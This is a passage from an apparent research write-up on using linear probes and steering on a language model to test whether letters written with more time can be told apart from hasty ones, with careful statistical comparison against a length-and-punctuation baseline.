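Equal scores don't guarantee equal quality either. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between KLiCKe's raters was 0.60 at first and 0.76 after they discussed their larger disagreements. If extra time usually improves a letter, the unhurried letter in an equally scored pair is probably still slightly better. A probe for quality like those of Chi and colleagues, trained on other letters, would show how much this matters.

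The researcher runs a language model on each letter without adding a question about it, then trains a linear probe on the last token's activation. The researcher can fix the layer in advance to avoid picking it by its results, as Laubrock did by comparing models at two-thirds of their depth. For the main test, the researcher trains the probe on three pairs of situations (600 letters) and uses it to predict the time limits for the fourth (200 letters). Each writer worked on only one pair, so the test letters come from new writers and cover new topics.

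### Working the result

The researcher also trains the probe on all the letters collected, including those that didn't meet the matching conditions.

| Method | Test letters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | All letters, random split | 0.85 |
| Probe | All letters, new topics and writers | 0.70 |
| Probe | 200 matched letters, new topics and writers | 0.58 |
| Length and punctuation only | The same 200 letters | 0.57 |

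On the random split, the probe can use signs that work for only one situation. For example, people with 40 minutes may often remember to ask the airline for the cost of a hotel. This doesn't help with letters about washing machines, and accuracy falls to 0.70 on new topics. There, the probe can still use the fact that unhurried letters are longer and better. Matching removes most of that difference, and accuracy falls to 0.58, though the smaller training set may explain some of the drop.

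An accuracy of 0.58 on 200 letters means 116 correct answers. The usual 95 percent interval is

0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 0.58 ± 0.07

or about 0.51 to 0.65. The interval just excludes 0.50, and a researcher might be tempted to report that the model detects effort significantly better than chance. But the classifier that uses only length and punctuation gets 114 letters right, two fewer than the probe. Matching to within 10 percent leaves small differences in length, and people in a hurry may leave out commas.

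Because both methods were tested on the same letters, the fairest way to compare them is to use the letters that only one of them classified correctly. Suppose there are 50 of these, 26 classified correctly by the probe and 24 by the baseline. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 89 percent of the time, so the result is no evidence that the probe is more accurate than the baseline.

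These calculations treat the 200 letters as independent, but they come from 100 writers. Laubrock calculated his intervals by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related texts, and the researcher could do the same, treating each writer's letters as a group.

The model may still have information about effort. The 95 percent interval for the probe's advantage over the baseline runs from about −6 to +8 percentage points, so a modest advantage is possible. If the probe and baseline disagreed at the same rate, a test would need about 780 letters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 5 points. The researcher can get close to that without recruiting anyone else by holding out each pair of situations in turn until all 800 letters have been tested. If careful readers who know the time limits of the other letters can't beat the baseline on these 200, the letters may contain hardly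 any trace of the extra half hour.

### What a positive result would still need

Suppose instead that the probe scores 0.66 on all 800 letters and the baseline scores 0.57. The researcher should then train the probe on low-scoring letters and test it on high-scoring ones, and vice versa, much as Kwon did with warm and neutral messages. A probe that works in only one direction may depend on signs specific to weak letters, such as uncorrected typos.

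The result should also hold in a base model, and preferably in base models from more than one developer. A post-trained model may have learned to grade essays from examples its developers supplied, and the probe might be detecting that ability. The researcher can also train the probe on either the base or the post-trained model and test it on the other, as Laubrock did, to see whether both encode the distinction along a similar direction. His work also gives a reason to probe the letter itself rather than a question placed after it. When he added 2,000 labelled judgments of authorship to a model's fine-tuning data, the model's answers shifted considerably, but the results of probes on the texts' own tokens changed little.

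A steering experiment would then test whether the direction affects what the model writes. The researcher gives the base model the first half of a letter by a held-out writer and steers the model toward "unhurried" or "hasty" while it writes the rest. Judges who don't know how each continuation was steered see pairs matched for length and polish score, and choose the one that seems to have taken more effort to write.

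Judging the continuations again relies on readers' guesses, which made poor labels, so the judges should first try to tell hasty from unhurried letters in the matched human set, where the time limits are on record. If they do no better than chance, their opinions about the continuations are worth very little. If they do better, the researcher can ask what they relied on, such as whether a letter answers an excuse the company is likely to make. The researcher can also count the wrong dates and order numbers in each continuation by checking it against the sheet of facts, which needs no judgment.

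Finally, the researcher should repeat the steering with directions for length and quality, and with random directions. If the quality direction changes the judges' choices as much as the proposed effort direction does in pairs matched for polish, the experiment gives no reason to call the proposed direction "effort".
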